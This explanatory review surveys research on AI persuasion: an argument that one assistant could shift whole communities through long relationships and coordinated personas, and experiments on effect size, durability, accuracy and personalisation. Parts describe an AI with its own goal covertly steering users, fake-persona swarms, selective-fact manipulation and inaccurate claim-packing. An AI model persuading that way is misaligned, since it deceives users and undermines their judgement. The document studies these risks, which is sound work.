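# AI Persuasion Through Long Relationships and Coordinated Influence on Online Communities

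## The argument and its parts

AI persuasion occurs when an artificial intelligence system changes people's beliefs, preferences or actions by communicating with them. Most experiments on it test chatbots built on large language models, programs that learn to write and converse from very large bodies of text, and most cover one person discussing one topic for a few minutes. Fewer studies consider a single system that could talk to millions of people, remember each of them for years, and appear in most of the places where they read and write. Its combined influence might exceed what any single advert or conversation could achieve, because it would act on individuals and their communities at the same time.

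Suppose a woman has used the same AI assistant for six years. It drafts her letters, keeps a record of her divorce and her mother's illness, and answers her questions about the news most mornings. In the gardening forum she reads, the same system writes the posts of several of the friendliest regulars. Her sister and two of her friends ask it for advice about money, schools and how to vote. If the system is biased against, say, a planned nuclear plant, she encounters that view in private, then in the forum, then over dinner with her sister and friends, who hold it sincerely and whom she has good reason to trust. Each of these encounters could seem unremarkable on its own.

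### Mass persuasion and individual persuasion

The case for worrying about such a system starts from two kinds of persuasion that the phrase "superhuman persuasion" tends to run together.

Mass persuasion by religions and national movements has changed what millions of people believe. Their strength comes less from a founder's eloquence than from followers who adopt a view, pass it on and make life awkward for anyone who rejects it. A norm can spread this way without any identifiable persuader. But mass persuasion can't be tailored to each person, since a speech or a poster has to use the same words for everybody.

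Strong individual persuasion, which means persuading a particular person who would rather not be persuaded, has a poorer record because its methods have been either unreliable or avoidable. Cult leaders and confidence tricksters succeed with some people but fail with many more, and they usually have to lie. People can avoid drugs that cloud judgement, provided they are free to stay away from them.

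An AI might change this. For almost anyone, there may be some human who could persuade them, such as a certain teacher, priest or old friend with the right manner and history. That human is usually elsewhere and could attend to only a few people anyway. The argument supposes an AI that is slightly more reliable and persuasive than each person's best-matched human, and that most people cannot in practice avoid. Such a system could persuade a large part of a community one by one. The members would then influence each other, as members of communities always have, which would add the strength of mass persuasion to that of individual persuasion.

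The argument, then, requires only an AI slightly more persuasive than the best-matched human for each person, not one that could convince anyone of anything. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an essay on whether political systems would withstand such an AI, takes its title from this lower threshold. The threshold is still demanding, because the best-matched human is much more persuasive than an ordinary canvasser, and people dispute how much room there is above skilled humans at all. The essay expresses growing doubt that there is much, since success at persuading others has long been tied to reproductive fitness, which would have given evolution plenty of time to sharpen the skill.

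### Six premises

Written out, the argument rests on six claims:

1. A conversation with an AI can change what a person believes, prefers or does (individual effect).
2. The change is larger when the system draws on what it has learned about that person (personal knowledge).
3. Contact over months or years leaves more behind than one conversation does (duration).
4. Very many conversations can push the same way and so serve one aim (coordination).
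5. People whom the AI has moved go on to move others, so that opinion in the group changes by more than the AI changed directly (multiplication).
6. Most people cannot, at a price they would accept, keep clear of the influence, including the part that reaches them through other people (unavoidability).

The argument does not lean on all six equally, and a rough calculation helps to show where the weight falls. Let *r* be the share of a community that the AI reaches, and *d* the average change that a conversation produces in those people, in points on a 0–100 scale of agreement. Let *a* be the degree to which the conversations pull together: 1 if they all push the same way, 0 if half push each way. Let *k* be the share of the change that survives until it matters, and *m* the social multiplier, which is the total change of opinion in the group divided by the change that the persuader caused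 directly. The average shift in the community is then roughly

*S* = *r* × *a* × *d* × *k* × *m*

Suppose, with invented values, that the AI reaches 60% of the community, every conversation pushes in the same direction, the average change is 5 points, 40% of that change lasts, and each lasting point leads to another half point as people talk to one another. The community then shifts by 0.6 × 1 × 5 × 0.4 × 1.5 = 1.8 points. If *r*, *a*, *d* or *k* is zero, the shift is zero. If nobody passes anything on, *m* is 1 and the shift is 1.2 points.

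The argument therefore requires a wide reach, some coordination, and some effect on individuals that partly lasts. It does not require personal knowledge, which contributes only by increasing *d*. A system with no information about its users could still persuade them if generic arguments worked well enough.

The argument depends only partly on duration. The effect must outlast the conversation, but a long relationship just strengthens the effect, and the argument would still hold in a weaker form without one. How much a long relationship adds depends on how fast the effect fades. If each month's conversations add 2 points and half of the accumulated shift fades before the next month, the total approaches 4 points. If only a tenth fades, it approaches 20. These figures assume that people respond to the fiftieth attempt at persuasion as they did to the first, which may well be false.

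Only an ambitious version of the argument, which claims that a whole community could turn, needs multiplication. Without it, an AI that moved a million people by two points would have no further effect, and a large advertising campaign might match it. For a whole community to turn, members must carry the view further and penalise dissent. The claim may also depend on a tipping point, a share of the group that must hold a view before the rest switch to it. The product above handles tipping points badly, since *m* would stay near 1 until the group passed such a point and then jump.

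When an AI's influence is unavoidable, people who notice it and mind it have no easy remedy. Unavoidability is easy to confuse with reach, but an AI that people liked could reach nearly everyone and shift their opinions even if each of them remained free to leave. Unavoidability also separates this case from the cult and the drug.

### Earlier statements

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Persuasion Tools*, an essay that Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2020, when the language model GPT-3 was new, is an early statement of several of these ideas. He listed six kinds of tool: analysers that work out which message suits which audience, feeds that select what people see, chatbots, coaches that advise a human persuader, drugs that make people suggestible, and specially crafted inputs that make a target agree (which he thought likely to work on AI systems but presumably not on humans). In one of his hypothetical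 cases, a system that has learned from millions of exchanges with similar people raises a topic, lets the target get flustered, sounds sympathetic and changes the subject. When it returns with its real argument a week later, half of the people it has prepared go along with it, compared with a baseline of one in ten. Kokotajlo made the figures up, but the case is a simple version of the long-relationship argument, since the system relies on patience and on other people's data.

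He labelled the essay speculation and did not expect a catastrophe from this source. He thought progress would probably be slow and gradual, with defences improving alongside, and would moderately reduce how well societies reason together. But he argued that small gains matter, such as a message replicating at a 10% higher rate. If each new holder of a view would otherwise pass it to one more person in the next round, the higher rate would bring in about 2.6 times as many people in the tenth round. He also expected the largest ideologies to have the most money and data for building such tools, which would leave fewer, stronger ideologies.

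Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, gave the relationship a more central role. Their main examples were companions, chatbots that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support, including Xiaoice, which began at Microsoft in Asia. According to an in-house study, Xiaoice users averaged 23 conversational turns per session, compared with nine when people text each other. Burtell and Woodside reasoned that such familiarity builds trust, which somebody could later use. For example, a virtual partner asked what to have for dinner might suggest a restaurant that pays for the mention. If the user has just watched a candidates' debate, the partner might ask what they thought of it and steer the conversation towards doubts about one of the candidates. When they wrote, Replika, another popular companion, had no long-term memory.

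They also listed reasons an AI might be less persuasive than a human. It has no body and no first-hand experience, and people may distrust the company or government behind it. They did not know whether people conform to an AI in private conversation the way they conform to the people around them.

They imagined an AI that persuades millions of people directly, rather than through a chain of people persuading others, and thought this could quickly change opinion on a mass scale. That requires a large direct effect. The combined argument above keeps the chain and adds private contact with an AI, so a small direct effect may be enough if community members then persuade one another.

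### Who sets the aim

The operator, whoever sets the aim of the persuasion, could be a company, a state or political campaign, or an AI system that pursues a goal of its own. A company that runs an assistant already has users, their stored conversations and their trust. Its aim might simply be to sell more or keep people talking. A state or campaign usually has none of these and must buy access, force others to provide it, or imitate it, for instance by running forum accounts under invented identities, or personas. When many such personas coordinate and adapt to replies, they form an AI swarm. Burtell and Woodside saw "astroturfing" as the forerunner of such swarms. They described it as the mass posting that the Chinese government is thought to use to look more popular, and they expected automation to make it much cheaper.

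An AI with its own goal is the most speculative operator. It would already be in the conversation, so it would need nobody's permission to enter, and it could act through people who believed they were following their own convictions.

The mechanism is the same for each operator, so evidence about one bears on the others. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* predicts that today's leading AI systems will give vast leverage to any power-seeking entity that controls them. Burtell and Woodside feared that human beliefs might come to depend on the few people who administer the systems, or drift towards whatever suits the machines' incentives. They also pointed out that a ban on commercial use could move persuasive power to states or criminals, so rules that bind one operator may favour another.

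AI persuasion may also happen without an operator. In 2022 Google asked one of its engineers, Blake Lemoine, to check whether its chatbot LaMDA used discriminatory language. During their conversations he came to believe that LaMDA was sentient, which Google had not intended. Because of cases like this, Burtell and Woodside left intent out of their definition of AI persuasion. Coordinated influence can also be unintended. If an AI system has a shared slant, meaning it leans the same way on some question with all or most of its users, then millions of conversations push users in the same direction even if nobody planned it.

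### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion is any change that communication causes in what someone believes, prefers or does, whether by fair or unfair means. Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement. The assistant in the opening example persuades its user without manipulating her if it accurately describes the safety record of nuclear plants and lets her weigh it. It manipulates her if it invents an accident. It also manipulates her if it gives her only true facts that favour one side while she believes she is getting a fair summary, because this deceives her about the state of the evidence.

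Other cases are harder to classify. Advertisers have long known that people respond better to adverts whose models look like them. Such an advert need not contain a false statement, but the resemblance is not a reason to buy the product. An assistant might raise a subject only on evenings when its user is tired and frightened. Schneier on Security's *Should There Be Limits on Persuasive Technologies?* leaves open how far targeting by mood, place and moment can go before it erodes free choice. It also warns against overrating these techniques, many of which are still "more smoke and mirrors than reality".

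The argument does not depend on where persuasion ends and manipulation begins. A system that used only honest reasons could still shift a whole community's opinion, and where the system was wrong, its users would all be wrong in the same way. The distinction between persuasion and manipulation matters more for deciding what a law could reasonably forbid.

### How experiments measure a change of mind

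In the usual design, researchers ask participants to rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, then randomly assign them to one of two groups. One group talks with an AI that argues for the statement. The control group talks with the AI about something unrelated or has no conversation. Everyone then rates the statement again. If the first group's average rises from 48 to 59 and the control group's from 48 to 50, the effect is 11 − 2 = 9 percentage points. Researchers subtract the control group's change because ratings also move for reasons unrelated to the AI. People reconsider when asked twice, and unusually extreme answers tend to be milder the second time. Some researchers skip the first rating because they worry that people who have just stated a position will defend it. They compare only the two groups' final ratings.

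Very different individual changes can produce the same average shift of 9 points. Everyone may have moved by 9, or one person in ten may have moved by 90 while the rest stayed put. In the first case, an opponent who started at 20 would end at 29 and still be an opponent.

Researchers test whether the change lasts by contacting the same people again some weeks later. Retention is the share of the immediate effect that they can still measure, so if a gap of 9 points has shrunk to 3, retention is one third. Follow-ups are expensive, and the people who don't return may differ from those who do.

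Following the psychologist Carl Hovland and his colleagues, Burtell and Woodside distinguish an opinion, the answer a person usually gives to a particular question, from an attitude, an inclination to approach or avoid something. They consider changes in attitude more dangerous because attitudes are more closely tied to behaviour. Agreement scales mostly record opinions, so some researchers also test behaviour. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, an issue of his newsletter on AI research, describes four experiments that covered donations to charity as well as views on policy. The experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, an average of fewer than three per person.

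Some doubt that experiments can settle the matter. *my brush with superhuman persuasion*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, argues that the term is too loose to test, that developers would soon learn to game any fixed benchmark, and that a contest such as an AI debating a human before a judge is probably meaningless as a measure of superhuman persuasion. This is a good objection to contests but a weaker one to randomised comparisons, which measure only how far particular people moved on a particular question after a given amount of contact, relative to similar people who had none. Applying such a result to six years of daily contact requires further assumptions about how effects fade, what repetition does and how other people react, and each assumption needs its own evidence.

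## What one conversation with an AI can change

Of the six premises, the individual effect has the most direct evidence. In experiments that ended in May 2026, a text conversation of about 15 minutes with an AI moved people's agreement with a political statement by roughly 13 points. No group of human persuaders in the same experiments did as well. When participants rated the statements again five to ten months later, about 2 of those points remained.

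### A contest with skilled humans

Earlier comparisons had suggested that an AI could match or beat crowd workers, people who do short online tasks for small fees, at persuasion. They left open whether skilled people with a strong reason to try would do better. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tried to give the humans as good a chance as possible in the four experiments that Clark described, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026).

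In the first experiment, each participant rated their agreement with one of ten positions on British policy. A custom website then paired them with a human persuader or a leading language model, and the two took strict turns sending messages. The median conversation lasted 6 turns and 14 minutes. The researchers instructed the models to persuade by giving information, the approach that had worked best in earlier research. They did not tell participants whether their partner was a person, and they disabled copying and pasting to stop people from using AI-written text. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a neutral topic.

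Four groups of humans competed with the AI, the canvassers in the third experiment and the others in the first:

| Human persuaders | Number | Help and incentives | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £10 bonus for the top tenth | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | Three hours of practice, prizes of up to £1,000 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | Choice of topics, about eight hours of paid research, the same prizes | 8.3 | 4.6 |
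| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 an hour, topics a week in advance, the same prizes | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The tournament lasted three weeks and had 1,154 entrants, and the researchers invited roughly the top tenth. Every debater had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The debaters came closest to matching the AI, but its effect was still about one and a half times theirs.

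Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated an effect for each human in the first two experiments, because an average can hide an exceptional individual. The highest estimate was 9.9 points, for a debater who had received coaching, compared with 13.9 for the AI in those experiments. The method adjusts individual results towards the group's average, which reduces the influence of luck but can also understate the effect of someone who really is exceptional. Without that adjustment, 3 of the 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's. Chance alone would produce about 16 if every human were exactly as good as the AI.

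Some opponents changed sides, so the effect was not limited to mild supporters growing warmer. Among people who at first opposed the position, 48% of those who talked with the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups. Some people near the midpoint would have crossed over anyway, so the AI's lead of about 16 percentage points is more informative than the 48%.

The researchers then tested whether humans could learn from the AI that had beaten them. They gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The debaters could talk to the AI, read its instructions, see how far each of their own past conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterward, they wrote longer messages with more facts. Their persuasiveness rose by 1.0 point, which could easily be chance (95% confidence interval −0.5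 to 2.5). They trailed the AI conversations in the same experiment by 6.0 points before the coaching and by 4.1 after it.

### More claims, delivered faster

The AI lost its advantage over coached debaters when it had to write short messages and wait before sending them. In the first experiment, the debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds over each, while the AI wrote 294 words and replied in less than a second. Hackenburg and colleagues added the restricted version of the AI in the second experiment. The difference between its effect and that of the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

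Language models follow word limits only loosely, so the researchers reset the AI's requested length every day to keep its average close to the human debaters'. If *E* is the debaters' average length, *M* the model's average so far and *p* the share of conversations already collected, the new target was (*E* − *pM*)/(1 − *p*). With *E* at 51 words, a model that had averaged 57 words by the halfway point would get a target of (51 − 28.5)/0.5 = 45. The AI's messages averaged 55 words overall. The restriction changed length and speed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

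The researchers attribute the difference to the number of claims a fast writer can fit into a conversation. They counted about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation from the unrestricted AI and about 12 from the slowed one. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The slowed AI's ratings fell most on how strong participants found its arguments and how much they had learned from it. Ratings of how well participants felt understood fell about half as much, and participants rated the slowed AI as more human.

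This is good evidence that the number of claims matters, but its link to persuasion is looser than the 89% suggests. The coached debaters added 1.6 claims per conversation, a rise of 54%, which implies a total of between four and five. The slowed AI made more than twice as many claims but persuaded no better. Human persuaders may therefore get more out of each claim, or make up for having fewer in some other way.

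The idea that an AI persuades through the claims it makes came from an earlier and larger project, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (the levers study). It tested 19 language models on 707 British political issues. Across three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025, 42,357 people took part a total of 76,977 times. Each AI received one of eight instructions at random. These included telling stories, appealing to the participant's moral values, drawing out the participant's views before arguing, and simply being as persuasive as possible.

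The instruction to supply facts and evidence worked best, shifting opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the plain instruction. Instructions to appeal to moral values or draw people out both did worse than the plain instruction. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 more points of persuasion. Because the instructions were randomly assigned, this is stronger evidence than a comparison between debaters and canvassers, who differ in many ways. However, an instruction to use facts may change more about a conversation than the number of facts in it. Knowledge of the individual participant added less than half a point.

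Neither project establishes why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim might persuade people a little more. A longer list might be more likely to contain the one argument that a particular person finds convincing. Or people might take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing any of them. How far the persuasion respects a person's judgement depends on which explanation is right, and the last comes close to manipulation.

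### The cost in accuracy

Many of the AI's claims were wrong. In the levers study, Hackenburg and colleagues used a language model with web search to score 466,769 claims for accuracy from 0 to 100. Its scores on a sample agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of the claims scored above 50, but accuracy fell when the AI was told to pack in information. With that instruction, 62% of claims from the March 2025 version of GPT-4o scored above 50, compared with 78% under the other instructions. For GPT-4.5, the share fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

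Training for persuasion also made models less accurate. The researchers built a second model that predicted how far a reply would move the participant, then used it to choose the best of at least a dozen candidate replies at each turn. This made open models, which anyone can download and modify, 2.3 points more persuasive and lowered their share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. It also made a small model that can run on a laptop about as persuasive as the August 2024 release of GPT-4o. The researchers used all their results to identify the conversations likely to be most persuasive, which had an average effect of 15.9 points. These conversations contained about 22 claims each, 30% of them inaccurate, while the average conversation contained fewer than six claims, 16% of them inaccurate.

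The falsehoods do not seem to have made the AI more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one large model to make up information, it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. Errors look more like a by-product of producing many claims quickly. An operator who cares only about persuading people therefore doesn't need to order an AI to lie, and can simply ask for plenty of evidence and use it whether or not it is accurate.

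The operator also can't count on the audience to object to inaccurate claims. In the contest with expert humans, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and participants' sense that their partner had made things up. People felt they had learned something just as often from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. The loss of accuracy is not inevitable, though. Some of the newer models in that contest were more accurate on average than the humans, while others were far less accurate.

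### How much of the effect lasts

The levers study followed up on conversations with GPT-4o after one month. In September 2026, the expert contest's researchers contacted everyone who had taken part, and 2,782 people from the three attitude experiments rated their statements again. They did so five to ten months after first taking part, with a median of ten.

| Source of persuasion | Immediate effect (points) | Interval | Later effect (points) | Retention |
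|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o conversation, ten issues | 8.8 | 1 month | 3.2 | 36% |
| GPT-4o conversation, wide range of issues | 9.0 | 1 month | 3.8 | 42% |
| Short text by GPT-4o, no conversation | 6.1 | 1 month | 3.0 | 50% |
| Conversation with newer AI models | 12.9 | 5–10 months | 1.9 | 14% |
| Conversation with a human persuader | 7.3 | 5–10 months | 0.4 | 5% |

The simplest explanation for the gap between roughly 40% after one month in the levers study and 14% after ten months is the extra time, but that works only if the fading slows down. An effect that kept 40% of its strength each month would fall to about 0.01% after ten months. If the two projects measured the same process, most of the change disappears within weeks and a small remainder fades slowly.

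The experiments may not have measured the same process. The later ones used newer models, all instructed to argue from information, whereas GPT-4o in the levers study had a mixture of eight instructions. Hearing many claims at once might change people's views a lot at first but have little lasting effect. Over ten months, people also have more time to see news, argue with friends and reconsider. The 14% retention estimate is also imprecise. The interval around the 1.9 points runs from 0.4 to 3.3, so retention could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 26%. Hackenburg and colleagues also preregistered their plan for the main experiments but not for the follow-up.

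The later figure for humans is even less certain, with an interval from −1.1 to 1.9, so we can't conclude that people forget human arguments faster. The difference between AI and humans after the delay was 1.5 points, with an interval from 0.5 to 2.4, so the AI probably kept some advantage. This is mildly surprising, because long messages that arrive instantly leave little time to think of objections, and psychologists have found that views people adopt without much scrutiny tend to fade first.

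An old worry about such experiments is that participants just tell researchers what they seem to want to hear. Politeness might explain a high rating two minutes after a friendly chat, but it is a much poorer explanation for a difference that lasts most of a year.

The levers study gives some reason to doubt that conversation is specially powerful. Immediately after the experiment, talking with GPT-4o was nearly 3 points more persuasive than reading a text of about 200 words. A month later, the conversation's effect was 3.2 points and the text's was 3.0, so most of the advantage was gone. The text is also far easier to put in front of people.

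The worked example of a community's total shift assumed an average change of 5 points and 40% retention, which left a lasting change of 2 points per person. Conversations with the newer models had a much larger immediate effect but left a lasting change of 1.9 points. A bigger immediate effect does not guarantee a bigger lasting one, so it is important to find out whether repeated conversations could renew the change as it fades.

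### From agreement to action

In the last of the four experiments in the expert contest, Hackenburg and colleagues gave 2,888 participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, some participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6, which had instructions to explain what a donation would achieve. Others talked with one of 18 canvassers from a company that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. Compared with a control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence. More people gave something after talking to the AI, and those who gave donated more.

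A threefold margin over professionals in their own trade is striking, but the sums were below £1 and came from money that participants had only just received. When the researchers offered a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, they detected no effect of either kind of conversation on how much people gave.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether conversations with an AI could lead people to sign petitions under their own names. It used eight real British petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the participant went to a separate website, entered a name and email address and agreed to receive updates from the organisation. In two experiments with 14,779 people, conversations averaging seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8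 percentage points in one and 19.7 in the other.

The conversations that changed people's opinions most did not also produce the most signatures. Across the first experiment's 15 combinations of AI model and conversation type, the correlation between the effect on support for a petition and the effect on signing it was 0.05. Across the eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few strategies. Filling the conversation with information about the issue was among the best ways to raise support and the worst of the eight ways to get signatures, though it still raised signing by 16 percentage points. A mixture of all the techniques raised signing by nearly 24 points.

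These correlations are based on 15 and eight data points. All the strategies increased signing by about the same amount, so there was little variation in signing to correlate with anything. The correlations also compare versions of the conversation, so they can't show whether the people who changed their minds were the ones who signed. In another analysis, Hackenburg and colleagues found that opinions moved mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mainly among people who already had. The AI seems to have both converted doubters and got sympathisers to act. An operator who wanted signatures, or perhaps turnout, might not need to change anyone's mind.

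We therefore can't use the 13-point effect on opinions to predict an effect on behaviour, in either direction. The evidence on voting has the same limit. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2025 *Nature* paper by Lin and colleagues, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, for the finding that AI can shift voters' preferences, and a 2026 *Cognition* paper by Landes and colleagues for changes in people's moral stance. But a preference stated after a chat may not carry through to a vote weeks later, and Hackenburg and colleagues list the choice of candidate among the higher-stakes outcomes for which their own results may not hold.

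### Whether persuasion has a low ceiling

One argument against superhuman persuasion is that skill at persuasion has a fairly low ceiling, more like skill at noughts and crosses than at chess. Two competent players of noughts and crosses will always draw, whereas a handful of chess players can beat nearly everyone else. Politicians famous for their persuasiveness have usually risen once, in circumstances that suited them, and have seldom repeated the feat somewhere different. Once salespeople have some basic training, their success depends mostly on finding the right customers and trying often. Hypnotists depend on subjects who want to be hypnotised. Skill tends to have a high ceiling where the rules are clear and success is easy to measure, but an audience is unpredictable and can push back.

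The contest with expert humans refutes one form of this argument, that the best humans have already reached the limit. In a short text conversation, the AI did better than world champions who had picked the topics, studied them for hours and stood to win £1,000. The limit is therefore at least 4 points above what the champions achieved.

Other results from the same experiments fit the sceptical view. Among humans, skill made little difference. Within a group, individual persuaders typically differed from the group's average by less than 1 point, and among the debaters Hackenburg and colleagues could detect no differences at all. Random crowd workers and coached international debaters were only 5 points apart. Eight hours with an excellent coaching tool made no clear difference. No persuader was far better than the rest, although one would expect a few to be if persuasion were like chess.

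The AI's advantage also disappeared when it had to write at the length and speed of a human. That suggests it won by saying more in the time available rather than by finding uniquely compelling words. Operators have no reason to slow their AI down, so this advantage is real, but adding more claims brings diminishing returns. The AI lost about 4 points when the number of claims was cut from 37 to 12. If the logarithmic pattern continued, tripling the number to more than 100 would add only about 4 points, and only if people were willing to read them. Increasing model size also brings diminishing returns. In the levers study, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that using ten times as much computing power in training adds 1.6 points, and a hundred times as much adds 3.2. Changes in how developers refined a model after its initial training mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be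 the same size, differed by 3.5 points.

The sceptics' point about audiences pushing back has hardly been tested. All the participants were paid volunteers in online studies, and those in the expert contest did not know whether they were talking to an AI. They had little reason to suspect that their partner was working against their interests. They were free to leave after two turns, and most stayed, which shows that the conversations were not unpleasant. Outside a study, few people would listen closely to a stranger's case for a policy for a quarter of an hour. Hackenburg and colleagues make a point similar to the one about salespeople, that in mass persuasion the number of people a message reaches can matter more than how persuasive it is. An AI that was no better than a canvasser but held a million conversations a day could have more influence than a much more persuasive AI that people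 ignored.

Speech might narrow the gap, because a person talking face to face can use tone of voice, presence and reputation, and an AI can't overwhelm the listener with text. But there is little evidence that these things add much to persuasion. In earlier research that the same authors cite, political videos were only slightly more persuasive than text, and attentive listening did not make video conversations more persuasive.

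The largest gap in this evidence is that every human persuader in the contest was a stranger to the person they were trying to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the AI's lead may not extend to people whom the audience already knows and trusts. The argument for community-wide influence sets its threshold at that kind of person, the human best matched to each listener, so beating a champion debater whom the listener has never met does not show that an AI has reached it.

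## What knowing the person adds

Unlike a champion debater, a close friend knows the listener and has their trust. Researchers can study the effect of knowing the listener separately from trust by giving an AI information about people it has never talked to. In the levers study, such information added less than half a point. But the profiles were short, and an assistant with years of stored conversations could draw on far more.

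### Four kinds of personalisation

Personalisation means fitting a message to the person receiving it. It covers several techniques, and evidence about one may not apply to the others.

Political campaigns were choosing messages by group long before language models existed. They sort people by age, party or personality, so the system receives a category and changes only which text it sends. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) describes earlier research in which this gave an advantage on only some issues. Adverts matched to personality can also be more persuasive, and *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) found in three studies that this advantage survived a pop-up warning. *The persuasive effects of political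 microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) pointed out that software could now automate the whole process by inferring people's personalities from what they read and then writing adverts to match.

A language model can also write a new message for each person. The operator puts a profile of that person in the prompt (the text the model reads before it replies), and the model picks arguments and wording to fit the profile. A profile may be six survey answers or several pages of text.

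Within a conversation, the model adapts each reply to what the person has typed so far. If someone opposes a new railway because of the noise, the next message can deal with noise. Every chatbot does this, so it is hard to isolate how much the adaptation adds to persuasion. The conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues tested in the levers study beat short texts at first, but they also gave the AI room to make more claims. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither customised nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. Changing a chatbot's manner may do little by itself. *Sensed but Not Told*, a study of AI persuasion that adapts to people's physiological signals, reviews experiments on charitable giving in which a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality affected trust and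 empathy but had no consistent effect on donations.

AI memory systems carry information from one conversation to the next. *Recalling Too Well* (2026), a study of these systems, describes how software extracts short notes from a conversation (for example, that the user is getting divorced), retrieves the ones that seem relevant to a later conversation, and inserts them into the prompt. The underlying model stays the same. In effect, the system compiles a profile that grows with use, without the user having to fill it in.

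### What short profiles add

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that personal data help AI persuade people. In the study, 900 people were each assigned a side on a question, such as whether students should wear uniforms, and debated a human or GPT-4 for ten minutes. Half of the opponents received six facts about the person they faced: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Compared with a human who lacked these facts, GPT-4 with them raised the odds of greater agreement with the opponent by 81% (95% confidence interval 26% to 161%). If 40% of people would have ended above a given level of agreement after debating the human, about 55% would have after debating the informed GPT-4.

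That comparison changes both the kind of debater and the personal data the debater has. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the data isolates what the data add. Salvi and colleagues first reported that this difference was statistically significant, with a *P* value of 0.04, but in September 2026 they corrected a calculation error. The corrected estimate is that the data raised the odds by 49%, with an interval from 3% lower to 128% higher and a *P* value of 0.07 (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026, *Author Correction*). From a starting point of 40%, GPT-4 with the data would reach about 50%, but anything from 39% to 60% is plausible. GPT-4 with personal data still beat the humans, but the experiment no longer shows that the data were the reason. Human debaters who received the same data did no better than those who didn't.

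Hackenburg and Margetts had already found no benefit from tailoring written messages to the reader. They asked GPT-4 for 200-word arguments on four American political issues, including sanctions on China and support for NATO. Participants read a message tailored to between one and nine of their own attributes, a message tailored to the wrong attributes, or the best generic message GPT-4 could write. The generic message moved opinion by 6.2 points, the accurately tailored one by 4.8 and the wrongly tailored one by 3.1. Chance could explain the difference between the generic and accurately tailored messages. Messages based on nine attributes did no better than messages based on one.

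The levers study gives the most precise estimate of what personal information adds. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three methods of using it. In the first, the model read the participant's initial rating and their explanation of it. In the second, they trained models on earlier conversations, this information, and nine demographic and political facts. In the third, a second model used all of this data to predict which reply would persuade that participant most. On average, personal information added 0.43 points, and no method added more than 1 point.

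| Experiment | Format | Information about the person | Effect of adding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues, as corrected | Ten-minute debate | Six facts | Odds 49% higher (−3% to +128%) |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | 200-word message | One to nine facts | −1.4 points (*P* = 0.23) |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Conversation of about nine minutes | Initial view and reasons, in some versions also nine facts | +0.43 points (0.22 to 0.64) |

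### Why the results differ

The findings conflict much less when we compare estimates of the same effect. The corrected interval from the debates is wide enough to include a very small benefit from knowing the person. The 81% figure doesn't isolate that benefit, because it compares an AI that had information about the person with a human who did not.

The choice of comparison matters in the written messages too. On NATO, the generic message moved opinion by 8.4 points, the accurately fitted one by 5.6, and the wrongly fitted one by 1.0. Comparing only the two fitted messages would make tailoring look very effective, even though the generic message beat both. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), which tested appeals for donations, also found that appeals fitted to the wrong person did worse than generic ones in both of its studies. Correctly fitted appeals beat generic ones only in the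 second. An operator with unreliable data about people might therefore do better to send them generic messages.

GPT-4 also had little room to argue in the debates, because Salvi and colleagues told it to write only a sentence or two at each stage. The most persuasive models in the levers study could make 25 claims in a conversation. Choosing points to suit the person should matter more when a persuader can make only three than when it can make 25, because at least one of 25 is likely to suit almost anyone. This might explain a larger benefit in the debates, if there was one, but none of the three experiments tested that explanation.

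The profiles may also have contained too little information. Age and party reveal little about why somebody distrusts nuclear power. Hackenburg and Margetts suggested that GPT-4 might misjudge what a group believes, or reduce its members to a stereotype that they find off-putting. They also suggested that the best argument for a policy may be the same for everybody. When critics warned against reading too much into the null result, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* and said they expected later experiments to find some advantage. The levers study, which they both worked on, found a tiny one.

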